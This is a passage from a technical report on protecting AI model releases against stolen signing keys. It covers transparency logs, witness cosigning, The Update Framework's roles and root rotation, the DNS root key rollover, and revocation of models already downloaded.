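3. It hashes h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈ and compares the result with the top hash in the checkpoint.

To forge a proof for a release that is not in the tree, the log's operator would have to find false hashes that still led to the same top hash, which is infeasible. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a proof for a log with a million entries needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

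A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a user saw the log when it had six entries, and it now has eight. The old top hash combined h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₆. The log supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈, and the verifier makes two calculations:

- H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆) must equal the old top hash.
- H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈)) must equal the new one.

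Both calculations use the same hashes for the first six entries, so those entries can't have changed. The user doesn't have to download any of them.

### When a log has two histories

These proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two trees. In a split view, the operator shows the victim a tree that contains a false release and shows everyone else a tree without it. Each tree is consistent with its own past, so every proof passes.

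No consistency proof connects the two trees, so they can never merge, and the operator must keep showing the victim the false tree for as long as the victim uses the log. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, describes such a fork as "permanent and easily detectable". It is easy to detect only if two users can compare checkpoints. *Fortress* (2026) points out that when users can communicate only through the server they are auditing, the server can intercept the messages that would reveal the fork.

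Independent witnesses can make this comparison on users' behalf. A witness stores only the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the operator submits a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof and adds its signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid. It never needs to download the log's entries. Verifiers reject checkpoints with too few cosignatures.

The number of cosignatures matters because different witnesses could sign different trees. If there are n witnesses, users require k cosignatures, and monitors (people or programs that watch the log for suspicious entries) require j, then at least k + j − n witnesses must have signed both the tree users see and the tree monitors see. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting trees, so a split view is impossible if k + j − n is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses.

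| Witnesses | Users require | Monitors require | Witnesses in common, at least | Dishonest witnesses tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | None; a split is possible even if all are honest |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last row comes from a warning in Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to adding a transparency log to a service that distributes public keys. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, also writes that users are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. The first row shows that this is too optimistic if monitors accept the same two cosignatures as users, because a single dishonest witness could then sign both trees.

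### CoSi and large groups of witnesses

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed CoSi, the main early design for witness cosigning, for use by certificate authorities, software publishers and logs. CoSi was meant to use thousands of witnesses, so that an attacker couldn't realistically control enough of them.

Attaching thousands of separate signatures to a release would be slow and bulky, so CoSi combines them into one Schnorr signature. The arithmetic is similar to FROST's, but each witness has its own complete key instead of a share of one, and the verifier checks the signature against a combination of the witnesses' public keys. The signature also records which witnesses were missing, so each verifier can decide whether enough took part.

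To avoid contacting every witness directly, the publisher arranges them in a communication tree, which is separate from the log's Merkle tree.

1. The publisher announces a signing round, and the announcement passes down the tree.
2. Each witness picks a secret random number and sends up a public value derived from it. Witnesses higher in the tree combine the values they receive.
3. The publisher sends down the statement and a hash that depends on it and on the combined value.
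4. Each witness computes its part of the signature, and the parts add up on the way back to the publisher.

Syta and colleagues tested up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, with a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between any two witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, signing took slightly over two seconds on average and under three at most. The paper's abstract gives the time for over 8,000 witnesses as "under two seconds", which is slightly less than the measured average. Collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a threshold-signing method tested for comparison became impractical beyond about 32.

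When nearly all the witnesses take part, the combined signature is less than 100 bytes long. Adding CoSi to an existing Certificate Transparency log server took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. The signing delay is no obstacle for AI releases, which take far longer to build and test. But the 8,192-witness test ran about 256 witnesses on each machine, so the results can't show whether thousands of separate organisations would agree to take part and keep their servers running.

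Syta and colleagues also worried that witnesses might go offline or refuse to sign. They suggested that a device could require many cosignatures for automatic updates but fewer when its owner installs an update by hand. Owners could then still install updates in an emergency, but an attacker could exploit the lower requirement by persuading an owner to install a false update.

### Witnessing in 2025 and 2026

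The witness networks now in use are much smaller than CoSi's simulations. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from a community that builds logs, reports 15 dedicated witness devices held by volunteers around the world. One organisation, Google's TrustFabric team, operates the system behind all 15, so they have the same weakness as signers who share an employer. Transparency.dev calls for more independent operators.

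Other organisations have since joined. Valsorda's keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, and he reports that collecting them adds less than a second. Geomys is Valsorda's own organisation and also runs the keyserver, so if it were dishonest, it could show one tree to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, then cosign both itself to give each the required two cosignatures. This is acceptable in a demonstration, but a laboratory that logs its own releases shouldn't count itself as a witness.

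IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists public witnesses for testing and staging. The testing witness has an Ed25519 key and a key for ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard based on Dilithium. IPng promises to support it until December 2029. These services show that small operators can run witnesses cheaply, but there is less evidence that ordinary release verifiers require witness cosignatures.

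### What detection depends on

Even a well-witnessed log reveals a false release only under four conditions.

| Condition | What an attacker can do if it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Verifiers reject releases that aren't in the log | Sign a false release and never log it |
| Control of the root key doesn't bring control of the log's key | Sign a checkpoint for a false log |
| Users and monitors see the same, current history | Log the release in a tree that only the victim sees |
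| Someone compares the log with the intended releases | Leave the false release in public view, unnoticed |

Common loaders don't check signatures at all, so for most AI models nothing rejects an unlogged release. Of the four arrangements in the OMS format for signing models, only the one that uses Sigstore includes a log. NVIDIA's instructions for checking its NGC models use a certificate but no log, so someone who misused NVIDIA's key could produce a model that passed the check without creating a public log entry.

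Go provides much stronger protection because its download tool checks an inclusion proof for every module it fetches, against a log that Google runs. In Certificate Transparency, browsers commonly accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate, and Apple allows logs up to 24 hours to add it. Anyone who relies on such a promise also depends on somebody checking later that the log included the certificate.

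An attacker who controls the log's key can give a victim a false promise or proof. Syta and colleagues calculated that stealing the keys of one certificate authority and two log servers was enough to defeat Certificate Transparency. In Sigstore, according to its *Rekor v2 GA*, verifiers receive the log's public key through The Update Framework, whose root file requires signatures from three of Sigstore's five key holders. An attacker who controlled three of the holders' keys could therefore make a victim's verifier trust a false certificate authority and a false log. Witnesses would help only if the verifier got the witnesses' public keys some other way.

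Monitors also need the latest history. An operator who gives them last month's checkpoint can hide everything added since then without creating a second tree. Valsorda's original code had this gap, and he closed it by checking the time on the witnesses' cosignatures. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, describes how old messages can also make an honest log look guilty. If the connection to the log isn't secure, an attacker can replay one of its old replies and make an inclusion check fail.

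### Comparing the log with what should be there

Witnesses don't check whether entries are legitimate. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people who have verified that a log operates correctly often forget to check whether its entries are safe to rely on. An attacker who follows every logging rule can exploit this oversight.

Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, designed a log for the Debian operating system and described how an attacker could hide a malicious release in it. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1, shows it only to the victim, and immediately publishes a clean version 1.3.0 for everyone. Other users update straight to 1.3.0 and probably never notice that 1.2.1 existed. Hof and Carle propose publishing on a fixed schedule, or raising an alarm when two releases come close together. A monitor would then investigate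 1.2.1, even though the log contained nothing invalid.

Hof and Carle tested their monitor on 3,010 historical Debian release files from April 2015 to June 2017. It repeatedly found several hundred programs at a time without matching source code. In 1,293 releases (43%), at least one package had changed without the expected increase in its version number. Hof and Carle treated these as errors in Debian's release process and concluded that the process would have to become stricter before such irregularities could serve as security alerts.

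The problem is probably smaller for a finished product, because these figures come from a version that Debian was still developing and changing several times a day. An AI laboratory might have a few dozen releases a year to check. But if its staff often publish corrected files without recording why, a false release could be mistaken for another unexplained correction.

Hof and Carle also proposed that each log submit its top hash to a log run by a different organisation. If Debian ran both logs itself, it would gain little extra protection against a split view, because an intruder who compromised one could probably compromise the other.

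### Why a copied key leaves no trace in the HSM's log

If a thief copies the key and signs releases on another machine, the HSM's record will still be accurate but won't show the theft. The owner can detect the theft only by comparing that record with a list of what users have received.

A laboratory can do this with three lists: the hashes that people approved, the hashes that the HSM signed, and the releases in the public log. Suppose that, over a year, the lists contain 40, 43 and 41 items. Matching them by hash might give these results:

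| Approved | Signed by the HSM | In the public log | Number | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 39 | Normal releases, unless someone deceived the approvers |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | A cancelled release, whose signed file may still exist |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Someone misused the signing system and published the result |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | Someone misused the signing system and may be holding files back |
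| No | No | Yes | 1 | A copied key, or a false key certified by a compromised root |

Comparing totals isn't enough, because one cancelled release and one false release would leave the totals equal. OpenAI's review of Apple's notarisation records was this kind of check, using Apple's records instead of a public log.

For a root key, the items to compare are the certificates it has signed. In most years it is expected to sign no new ones, so any new certificate deserves investigation. Verifiers must require a log entry for each intermediate certificate as well as for each release, or a single false signature by the root could stay hidden. Recordings of key ceremonies can help confirm which certificates are genuine.

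If one administrator can edit all three lists, an intruder with that administrator's access can make them match. The HSM should therefore produce its own record instead of relying on the server that sends it requests. The laboratory can also hash its private records into a Merkle tree and send only the top hash to an outside log every hour. The hash reveals nothing about unreleased products, and an intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour's entries without detection.

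### Logs for software, models and AI services

Rekor, Sigstore's log, is the most relevant to signed models. Version 2, generally available since October 2025, returns an inclusion proof when someone submits a signature. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that AICR, an NVIDIA software project, uses this version by default so that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it. Someone can still keep a signature out of the log, but verifiers that require a log entry won't accept it.

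When Sigstore announced Rekor v2, it promised to add witnessing soon. Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in version 2.0.1, released a month later. The software can therefore collect cosignatures, but users are better protected only if their verifiers require them.

Sigstore relies on the people who sign releases to monitor their own log entries. The free tool rekor-monitor can watch for a particular identity and alert a developer if someone else obtains a certificate in their name. Sigstore also plans to start a new log periodically, so monitors have to follow each new one. For Go modules, the independent services gopherwatch and Source Spotter can email maintainers when new versions appear. No comparable public service seems to watch for unexpected releases from the main AI laboratories.

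If a log stores only hashes, investigators who find an unknown model's hash know that someone signed the model but may never obtain the file. Hof and Carle's log also kept source code, which took up 396 gigabytes after two years. A single large model can be bigger than that, so a laboratory would probably have to keep the files outside the log and let auditors request them.

Apple uses a public log for an AI service that users never download. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs Apple's larger models in its data centres when a phone or computer can't handle a request itself. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company puts a measurement (in effect a hash) of all the code that runs on these servers into the log. Each server proves to the user's device which software it is running, and the device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements are in the log.

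Apple (2026) describes a further check before a server enters service, in which a program compares the server's measurements with approved values from the log during a signing ceremony. The wider process requires approval by several people, and a server must pass five checks before Apple's offline certificate authority certifies it.

Outside researchers can monitor the PCC log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* provides tools for listing releases, checking the log's consistency and downloading the software. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so software may handle users' data for months before researchers can examine it.

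The cryptography makes tampering with the log detectable rather than impossible, although Apple calls the log "cryptographically tamper-proof". Apple also signs the server software, operates the service and writes the software that performs the check on users' devices. Someone who controlled the key for Apple's device updates could remove the check. PCC is still the clearest example of an AI developer making public logging a condition of use, and laboratories that serve their models online could follow it.

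*NovaFabric* (2026) proposes similar records for AI agents. The proposed system signs an account of each agent session, adds a trusted timestamp and enters the result in a log with witnesses. If an agent helped to prepare a release, investigators could use this record to see what the agent did, provided that the recording software made the entry accurately.

### When detection comes after the harm

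A log doesn't stop a user from installing a false release. Syta and colleagues make this objection to Certificate Transparency, where clients usually check the logs only afterwards. Before the check happens, an attacker could install malware that disables it. An attacker who controls the victim's network could also block access to honest logs indefinitely.

Requiring proofs and cosignatures before installation deals with both problems, because the verifier can check them without a network connection. The attacker then has to make the false release public before anyone can install it. Syta and colleagues argue that this makes a stolen key much less useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Valsorda describes transparency as "reputation staking", because an operator who adds a false entry can't later deny it.

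This is a good reply for attacks that depend on secrecy. A spy agency that wanted to give one target an altered model would have to leave permanent evidence of it, and so would a developer acting under government pressure. The reply is much weaker against thieves who need only a few minutes. The malicious LiteLLM package was public, but it could steal users' credentials for 26 minutes before anyone reported it.

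Witnesses could prevent some attacks if they did more than check consistency. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could refuse a second file with the same version number, or rebuild software from its source before cosigning. Today's general-purpose witnesses don't examine entries. A verifier could instead wait until a release had been in the log for a day, which would give monitors time to object but would delay urgent security fixes.

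## Limiting what a stolen key can do, and replacing the root

When a log or an audit reveals a false signature, the owner still has to make verifiers stop accepting the key that produced it. The root key can authorise a replacement release key. Replacing the root itself is harder, because verifiers normally trust a new root on the strength of the old root's signature, and a thief who can use the old root can produce that signature too.

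The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its root keys, is the most developed attempt to deal with both situations. Its designers assumed that attackers would eventually get some of the keys, so they divided authority to let each key do as little as possible. They had ordinary software in mind, but models signed through Sigstore already depend on TUF.

### Dividing authority between roles

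*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the update systems of the time, including those of Ubuntu, Red Hat and Firefox. Every system that checked signed files accepted the signature of a single key. Samuel and colleagues argued that an updater needs to check whether a file is genuine, whether it is the latest one, and whether it belongs with the other files on offer. They counted an attack as successful even if it only kept a user on an old version without the updater detecting it, because old versions often have known security flaws.

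TUF gives these responsibilities to four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role, including itself | Offline |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files that users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline or online |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online |

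The targets keys are therefore TUF's release keys. (Samuel and colleagues call the snapshot role "release", so the two are easy to confuse.) The TUF specification recommends keeping snapshot keys offline, but TUF's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows them online so that a project can publish continuously. A laboratory that releases a few models a month loses little by keeping them offline.

When a verifier looks for a new release, it first updates its root file and then works from the timestamp to the release.

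1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date.
2. If the timestamp file points to a new snapshot, it downloads the snapshot and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file.
3. The snapshot gives the version of the current targets file. The verifier downloads that file and checks the targets role's signatures.
4. It downloads the release and compares its size and hash with the targets file.

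Any role can have several keys and a threshold, and the verifier counts separate signatures. Samuel and colleagues think thresholds matter most for the root and targets roles, and suggest that even 2-of-2 gives a small project some protection. 2-of-2 does help, but 2-of-3 would also survive the loss of a key. They also advise generating the keys with different software, which would limit the effect of a fault like eMudhra's.

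The targets role can delegate part of its authority. A laboratory could let its speech team sign only files in a folder called speech, so that a thief with that team's keys could not replace the laboratory's chat model. Samuel and colleagues tried this on PyPI, which then had over 8,000 libraries, by giving each library its own role. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, which is close to the 446 kilobytes that the existing tool, without this protection, already downloaded at each run.

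### What each set of keys allows

The next table adapts Samuel and colleagues' analysis. In every row, the attacker can answer the verifier's requests, for example by controlling the download server. The attacker has no keys in the first row, and in the other rows controls enough keys to meet the threshold of each role listed.

| Keys the attacker controls | Install malicious files? | Hide new releases? | Mix old and new files? |
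| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | Until the timestamp file expires | No |
| Snapshot, targets or both | No | Until the timestamp file expires | No |
| Timestamp, with or without targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
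| Root | Yes | Without limit | Yes |

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker with a stolen key can hide a new release. The Update Framework suggests about one day for the timestamp and snapshot files and one year for the targets and root files. With those dates, an attacker who steals only the timestamp key can hide a new release for about a day. If the snapshot key is on the same server and the attacker takes both, they could hide a security fix for up to a year.

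The table also understates how dangerous the targets keys often are. An attacker who has only those keys can sign a false list of files, but verifiers won't use it until the snapshot and timestamp roles point to it. Many projects automate those two roles. If the server signs a new snapshot whenever it receives a validly signed list, the attacker only needs permission to upload the false list.

Samuel and colleagues assume that the publisher's internal development process is secure. TUF would not have stopped an attack like the one on LiteLLM if the corrupted pipeline had been able to get its output into the targets file.

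### Old files, withheld files and enormous version numbers

An attacker can do harm even with files that the owner signed. The Update Framework (TUF)'s *Security* defines a rollback attack as one in which the attacker offers files older than those the user has already seen. TUF numbers each metadata file (the signed files that describe releases), and a verifier rejects any file with a lower number than the one it has stored. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the current files after newer ones exist. Checking the numbers doesn't catch this because none of them has gone down, so TUF relies on expiry dates. When the timestamp file expires, the verifier can detect that it should have received a newer one, but it can't force the attacker to provide it.

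Expiry only works if the device has the right time. Samuel and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change the clock can make the device keep accepting an expired file.

Rollback protection makes a fast-forward attack possible. Suppose the genuine timestamp file is number 500. An attacker who briefly controls the timestamp key signs number 2,000,000,000, and the verifier stores it. After the owner replaces the key, the genuine number 501 looks like a rollback. TUF therefore requires the verifier to delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root file replaces the keys of either role, so the owner can restart from a normal number.

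### Replacing the root, one version at a time

A root file in The Update Framework (TUF) lists the root role's own keys, so the owner replaces a root key by publishing a new root file. Under TUF's rules, a verifier that trusts version N of the root file does the following.

1. It asks the server for version N+1. If there isn't one, it goes to step 5.
2. It checks that enough keys listed in version N have signed the new file, counting each key only once.
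3. It checks that enough keys listed in version N+1 have signed it as well.
4. It checks that the number inside the file is exactly N+1, saves the file and returns to step 1 with this as its trusted version.
5. It checks that the last version it accepted has not expired.

The old keys' signatures authorise the change, and the new keys' signatures show that their holders can use them, which prevents anyone from mistakenly transferring the root to keys that nobody has. If the old root needs two signatures and the new one needs three, the new file must have two from the old list and three from the new list. A signature from a key on both lists can count towards both requirements.

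A laptop that has been off for three years may still trust version 4 of the root file when the current version is 9. It downloads versions 5 through 9 in order, and can use the intermediate ones even if they have expired. The publisher therefore has to keep every root file available.

### A 3-of-5 root with stolen keys

Suppose version 7 of a laboratory's root file lists keys A, B, C, D and E and requires three signatures.

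A thief who copies A still needs two more signatures to change the root. The laboratory writes version 8, which lists B, C, D, E and a new key F. The holders of B, C and D sign it, and those three signatures meet both thresholds. Any verifier that has accepted version 8 no longer counts signatures made with A.

A thief who copies both A and B is still one key short of the three needed. In that case, version 8 lists C, D, E, F and G, and the holders of C, D and E can authorise it without anyone else. If E's holder is ill, the laboratory can still proceed, because copying a key leaves the original with its holder. The holders of A, C and D can supply the three old signatures, and the holders of C, D and F can supply the three new ones. Using the stolen key A does no harm here, because the verifier counts A's signature only as approval of this particular file.

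Retired keys still need protection. Verifiers that have version 8 of the root file ignore them, but those that haven't received it still trust version 7. A thief who has keys A and B and later steals C can attack those verifiers. The holders should destroy a retired key once they are sure nobody needs it for signing.

If the thief has A, B and C, the procedure fails. The thief can write their own version 8, which lists three keys they generated, X, Y and Z. They sign it with A, B and C to meet the old threshold and with X, Y and Z to meet the new one, and it passes every check.

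The laboratory can publish a genuine version 8, since it still has all five keys. A verifier will accept whichever version 8 it receives first. If that is the laboratory's, and the laboratory has removed all three stolen keys, the thief is locked out of that verifier. If it is the thief's, the verifier will then require a version 9 signed by X, Y and Z, which the laboratory can't produce. The laboratory can't tell from its own records which version 8 each verifier accepted.

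Fedora, a Linux distribution, faced this difficulty in August 2008, when an intruder broke into its package-signing server. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might also have been able to use. At about the same time, an intruder got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed its hardware had kept the key itself safe, but it had no secure way to make users' machines reject the malicious packages.

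### Recovery outside the system

Once a thief has enough root keys, the owner has to deliver a new root by a channel that doesn't depend on the old one. An AI developer could ask Apple, Microsoft or Google to distribute it in a platform update, or have customers install it from a known website. These channels depend on their own roots, which the thief probably doesn't control.

Replacing the root does not remove malware from affected machines. According to The Update Framework, it is safest to assume that the attackers have already installed some, and safe recovery is "nearly impossible". This is a strong reason to make the root threshold hard to reach. The owner should also choose the outside channel before it is needed and tell customers about it, because an unexpected email asking them to install a new root would look exactly like an attack.

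A publisher could also give verifiers a standby root from the start, with keys held by different people in a different place. If the verifier accepts the standby root only for replacing the main one, the publisher can recover without a separate channel. But an attacker could steal the standby keys instead. If an attacker has a 1% chance a year of gaining enough keys for either root, and the two risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one is almost 2%. A standby root therefore seems worthwhile only if its keys are much better protected than the main ones, which is possible because they are needed only to replace the main root.

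### A client that would accept an outdated root

Verifiers have to carry out every step of a root replacement. A flaw disclosed in 2025, CVE-2025-2885, meant that tough, a TUF client that Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains, skipped part of step 4. GitHub's *tough root metadata version is not checked for sequential versioning* (2025) explains that tough downloaded root files in order but did not check that the version number inside each file was the next one.

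Suppose a thief steals the targets key, and the laboratory publishes version 7 of the root file with a new targets key but the same root keys. A user's client accepts version 7 and asks for version 8. An attacker who controls the server's storage takes the old version 6, renames it as version 8 and sends it. The root holders signed version 6, and version 7 still lists their keys, so both signature checks pass. The client now trusts the stolen targets key again.

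The attacker must control the storage and have an old root file signed by enough of the keys that the client now trusts. If the client performs the final check, that file must also be unexpired. To install malware, the attacker must also control the old timestamp, snapshot and targets keys. GitHub's database rates the flaw as moderate, which seems fair, but the client could undo a revocation even if the owner had done everything right.

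AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) announced the fix on 27 March, along with fixes for three related flaws. One made tough miss some rollbacks, and another made it store a timestamp file it had correctly rejected, which could then make it refuse valid updates. A project that tests whether TUF clients follow the specification had found the flaw in root handling. Laboratories that write their own verifier should probably run such tests, because ordinary use never exposes such an error.

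### The DNS root key change of October 2026

Geoff Huston explains in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) that no higher key can sign a replacement for the DNS root key, so the old key signs the new one. A new key took over on 11 October 2026, for only the second time since 2010.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 26 April 2024 | PTI generates the new key at a ceremony |
| 24 July 2024 | IANA publishes the new key on its website |
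| 11 January 2025 | The root zone starts to include it, under the old key's signature |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that have seen it for 30 days start to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key |

These dates come from IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) and *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and from a presentation to DNS-OARC, a forum for DNS operators. The whole change takes three years, and IANA is scheduled to generate the next key the day after it deletes the old one.

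Resolvers, the servers that look up and check DNS answers for users, apply the 30-day wait automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that someone trying to introduce a false root key would have to keep control for over a month before resolvers trusted it. TUF has no such delay, so a thief with three of five root keys can make a verifier accept a false successor within seconds. The DNS wait makes it harder to turn a brief theft into lasting control, but it doesn't stop a thief who can use the root key from immediately forging answers for any resolver whose traffic they control.

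The wait also slows down a legitimate emergency replacement. PTI and ICANN avoided this delay by introducing the new key 21 months before they planned to use it. According to a notice on the Menog mailing list, they could switch to it sooner if necessary. From February 2025, most resolvers therefore trusted a spare key.

It was hard to know before the rollover how many resolvers trusted the new key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that over 95% had adopted it after about 500 days, based on signals that resolvers send to the root servers. Huston measured users instead, with test queries hidden in online advertisements. In April 2026 he found that among users whose resolvers check signatures, under 20% had resolvers that trusted the new key. He doubted this result because his test draws information from certain failed lookups, but when a lookup fails,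 the DNS tries another server.

The change itself is better evidence than either measurement. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN reported on 15 October that the change had gone as planned. It had received reports of problems on some systems and was assessing whether the change had caused them. If four-fifths of those users had depended on resolvers without the new key, the failures would have been obvious.

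Similar uncertainty led the operators to postpone the previous change from October 2017 to October 2018. They could wait because nobody had stolen the key. Practising the change regularly has also proved difficult. Wessels and Arends write that the original plan was to change the key every three years, and Huston gives the target as five, but the first two keys each signed for about eight. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies, and the operators had to retire a key generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the HSMs that held it.

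After a theft, there is no time for this kind of schedule. In October 2026 the hardware wallet maker Keystone decided to destroy devices after the theft of a verification key. A company can destroy devices it still has or can recall, but it can't destroy every copy of a file that thousands of people have copied.

### Revoking quickly or slowly

Samuel and colleagues distinguish two ways to end trust in a key. Implicit revocation happens automatically, for instance when a certificate expires. Explicit revocation requires a message telling verifiers to stop trusting the key, and an attacker who can block that message can keep the key trusted. The two work best together, because an expiry date limits how long the attacker can do this.

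Some verifiers never act on a revocation message. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the resolvers that send signals still listed the first DNS root key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. Likewise, software that does not look up revocations could still accept eMudhra's weak keys.

When the revocation message arrives, it can break legitimate software, because the same key signed both the genuine and the forged releases. Delaying revocation gives users time to move to newly signed versions, but their systems will still accept forgeries in the meantime.

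Suppose, with invented numbers, that immediate revocation would stop a genuine application for 100,000 users. If the developer waits 30 days, all but 5,000 will have updated. A thief who has the key and uses it could infect 500 machines a day, or 15,000 in that time, and the developer considers one infection as bad as 20 users losing the application. If p is the chance that a thief really does this, the costs are

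immediate revocation = 100,000

waiting = 5,000 + p × 15,000 × 20

The two are equal when p is about 32%. Below that, waiting is better. If the operating system has a second check that would stop nine-tenths of the infections, waiting is better for any p. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it gave Mac users about a month in both of its 2026 cases. Evidence of actual misuse should end the wait, since it moves p close to 100%.

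The developer can reduce the cost of acting quickly by preparing new releases first, and by having reliable timestamps on the old ones.

TUF avoids much of the dilemma because its targets keys sign a list of files instead of the files themselves. After a theft, the holders of the root keys appoint new targets keys, whose holders sign a new list without the false files. The genuine files remain available and unchanged. An operating system that checks a signature inside each application at launch can't switch keys without replacing the application.

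### Models that people have already downloaded

All these methods rely on a verifier that checks again. Users who verify a model normally do so once, after downloading it, and the loader doesn't repeat the check, so revoking the key has no effect on that copy. Revocation also has no effect on copies on offline machines, which are common in hospitals, factories and government agencies, or on the quantised and retrained versions that other people have made from a false model.

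The OpenSSF Model Signing format appears to define no expiry date for a release, no procedure for revoking one and no release number that would reveal a rollback. An attacker can therefore pass off last year's model, with a known weakness and its original valid signature, as the current one. If the developer signs with a certificate, its expiry date applies to the key and not the model, and a bare key has no expiry date.

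The signer's choice of arrangement also affects how users learn about a new root. Sigstore can replace its root through TUF, and verifiers that go online will receive the new one. A user who relies on a saved copy of NVIDIA's certificate has to find out some other way if NVIDIA replaces it.

A signing format can reasonably describe one release and leave the relation between releases to another system, and TUF could be that system for models. A laboratory would list the hash of each model's files in the targets file. TUF signs only this list, so the size of the weights makes no difference. Researchers often need older models to repeat an experiment, and TUF allows this because its rollback rule applies to the list, so the newest list can still contain a model from 2024. To withdraw a model, the laboratory removes it from the list, which stops new downloads through TUF but doesn't affect existing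 copies.

The OpenSSF format keeps the signature in a separate file, so a laboratory can sign an old model again and users have to download only that small file. After a root compromise, recovery could go as follows.

1. The laboratory works out the earliest date on which the thief could have used the key.
2. It establishes the hashes of its genuine releases from records that the thief could not change, such as approvers' own notes, an evaluator's signed record or a public log.
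3. It creates a new root and delivers it through the channel it chose beforehand.
4. It signs the manifests of its genuine releases again, under the new root.
5. It publishes the hashes of all the false files it knows about.
6. Users download the new signatures and check the copies they already have.

The laboratory must not skip the second step and sign whatever is in its archive. An intruder who could reach the signing system may also have been able to put a model in the archive, and the laboratory would then sign that model under the new root.

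The last step depends on users, and many won't do it. A loader could do it for them by hashing each model once, saving the result, and comparing it every day with a signed list of withdrawn models. A list of 10,000 SHA-256 hashes takes up only 320 kilobytes, so even an isolated site could bring it in on a USB stick each month. The list would catch exact copies of known false models but miss any variants. Requiring a current signature would catch those, but it would also block every model that nobody has signed again.

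Some genuine models will fall into that group because their developer has shut down or stopped supporting them. A user can reasonably accept such a model if a public log shows that its signature existed before the theft. Otherwise the user would need an independent record of the model's hash.
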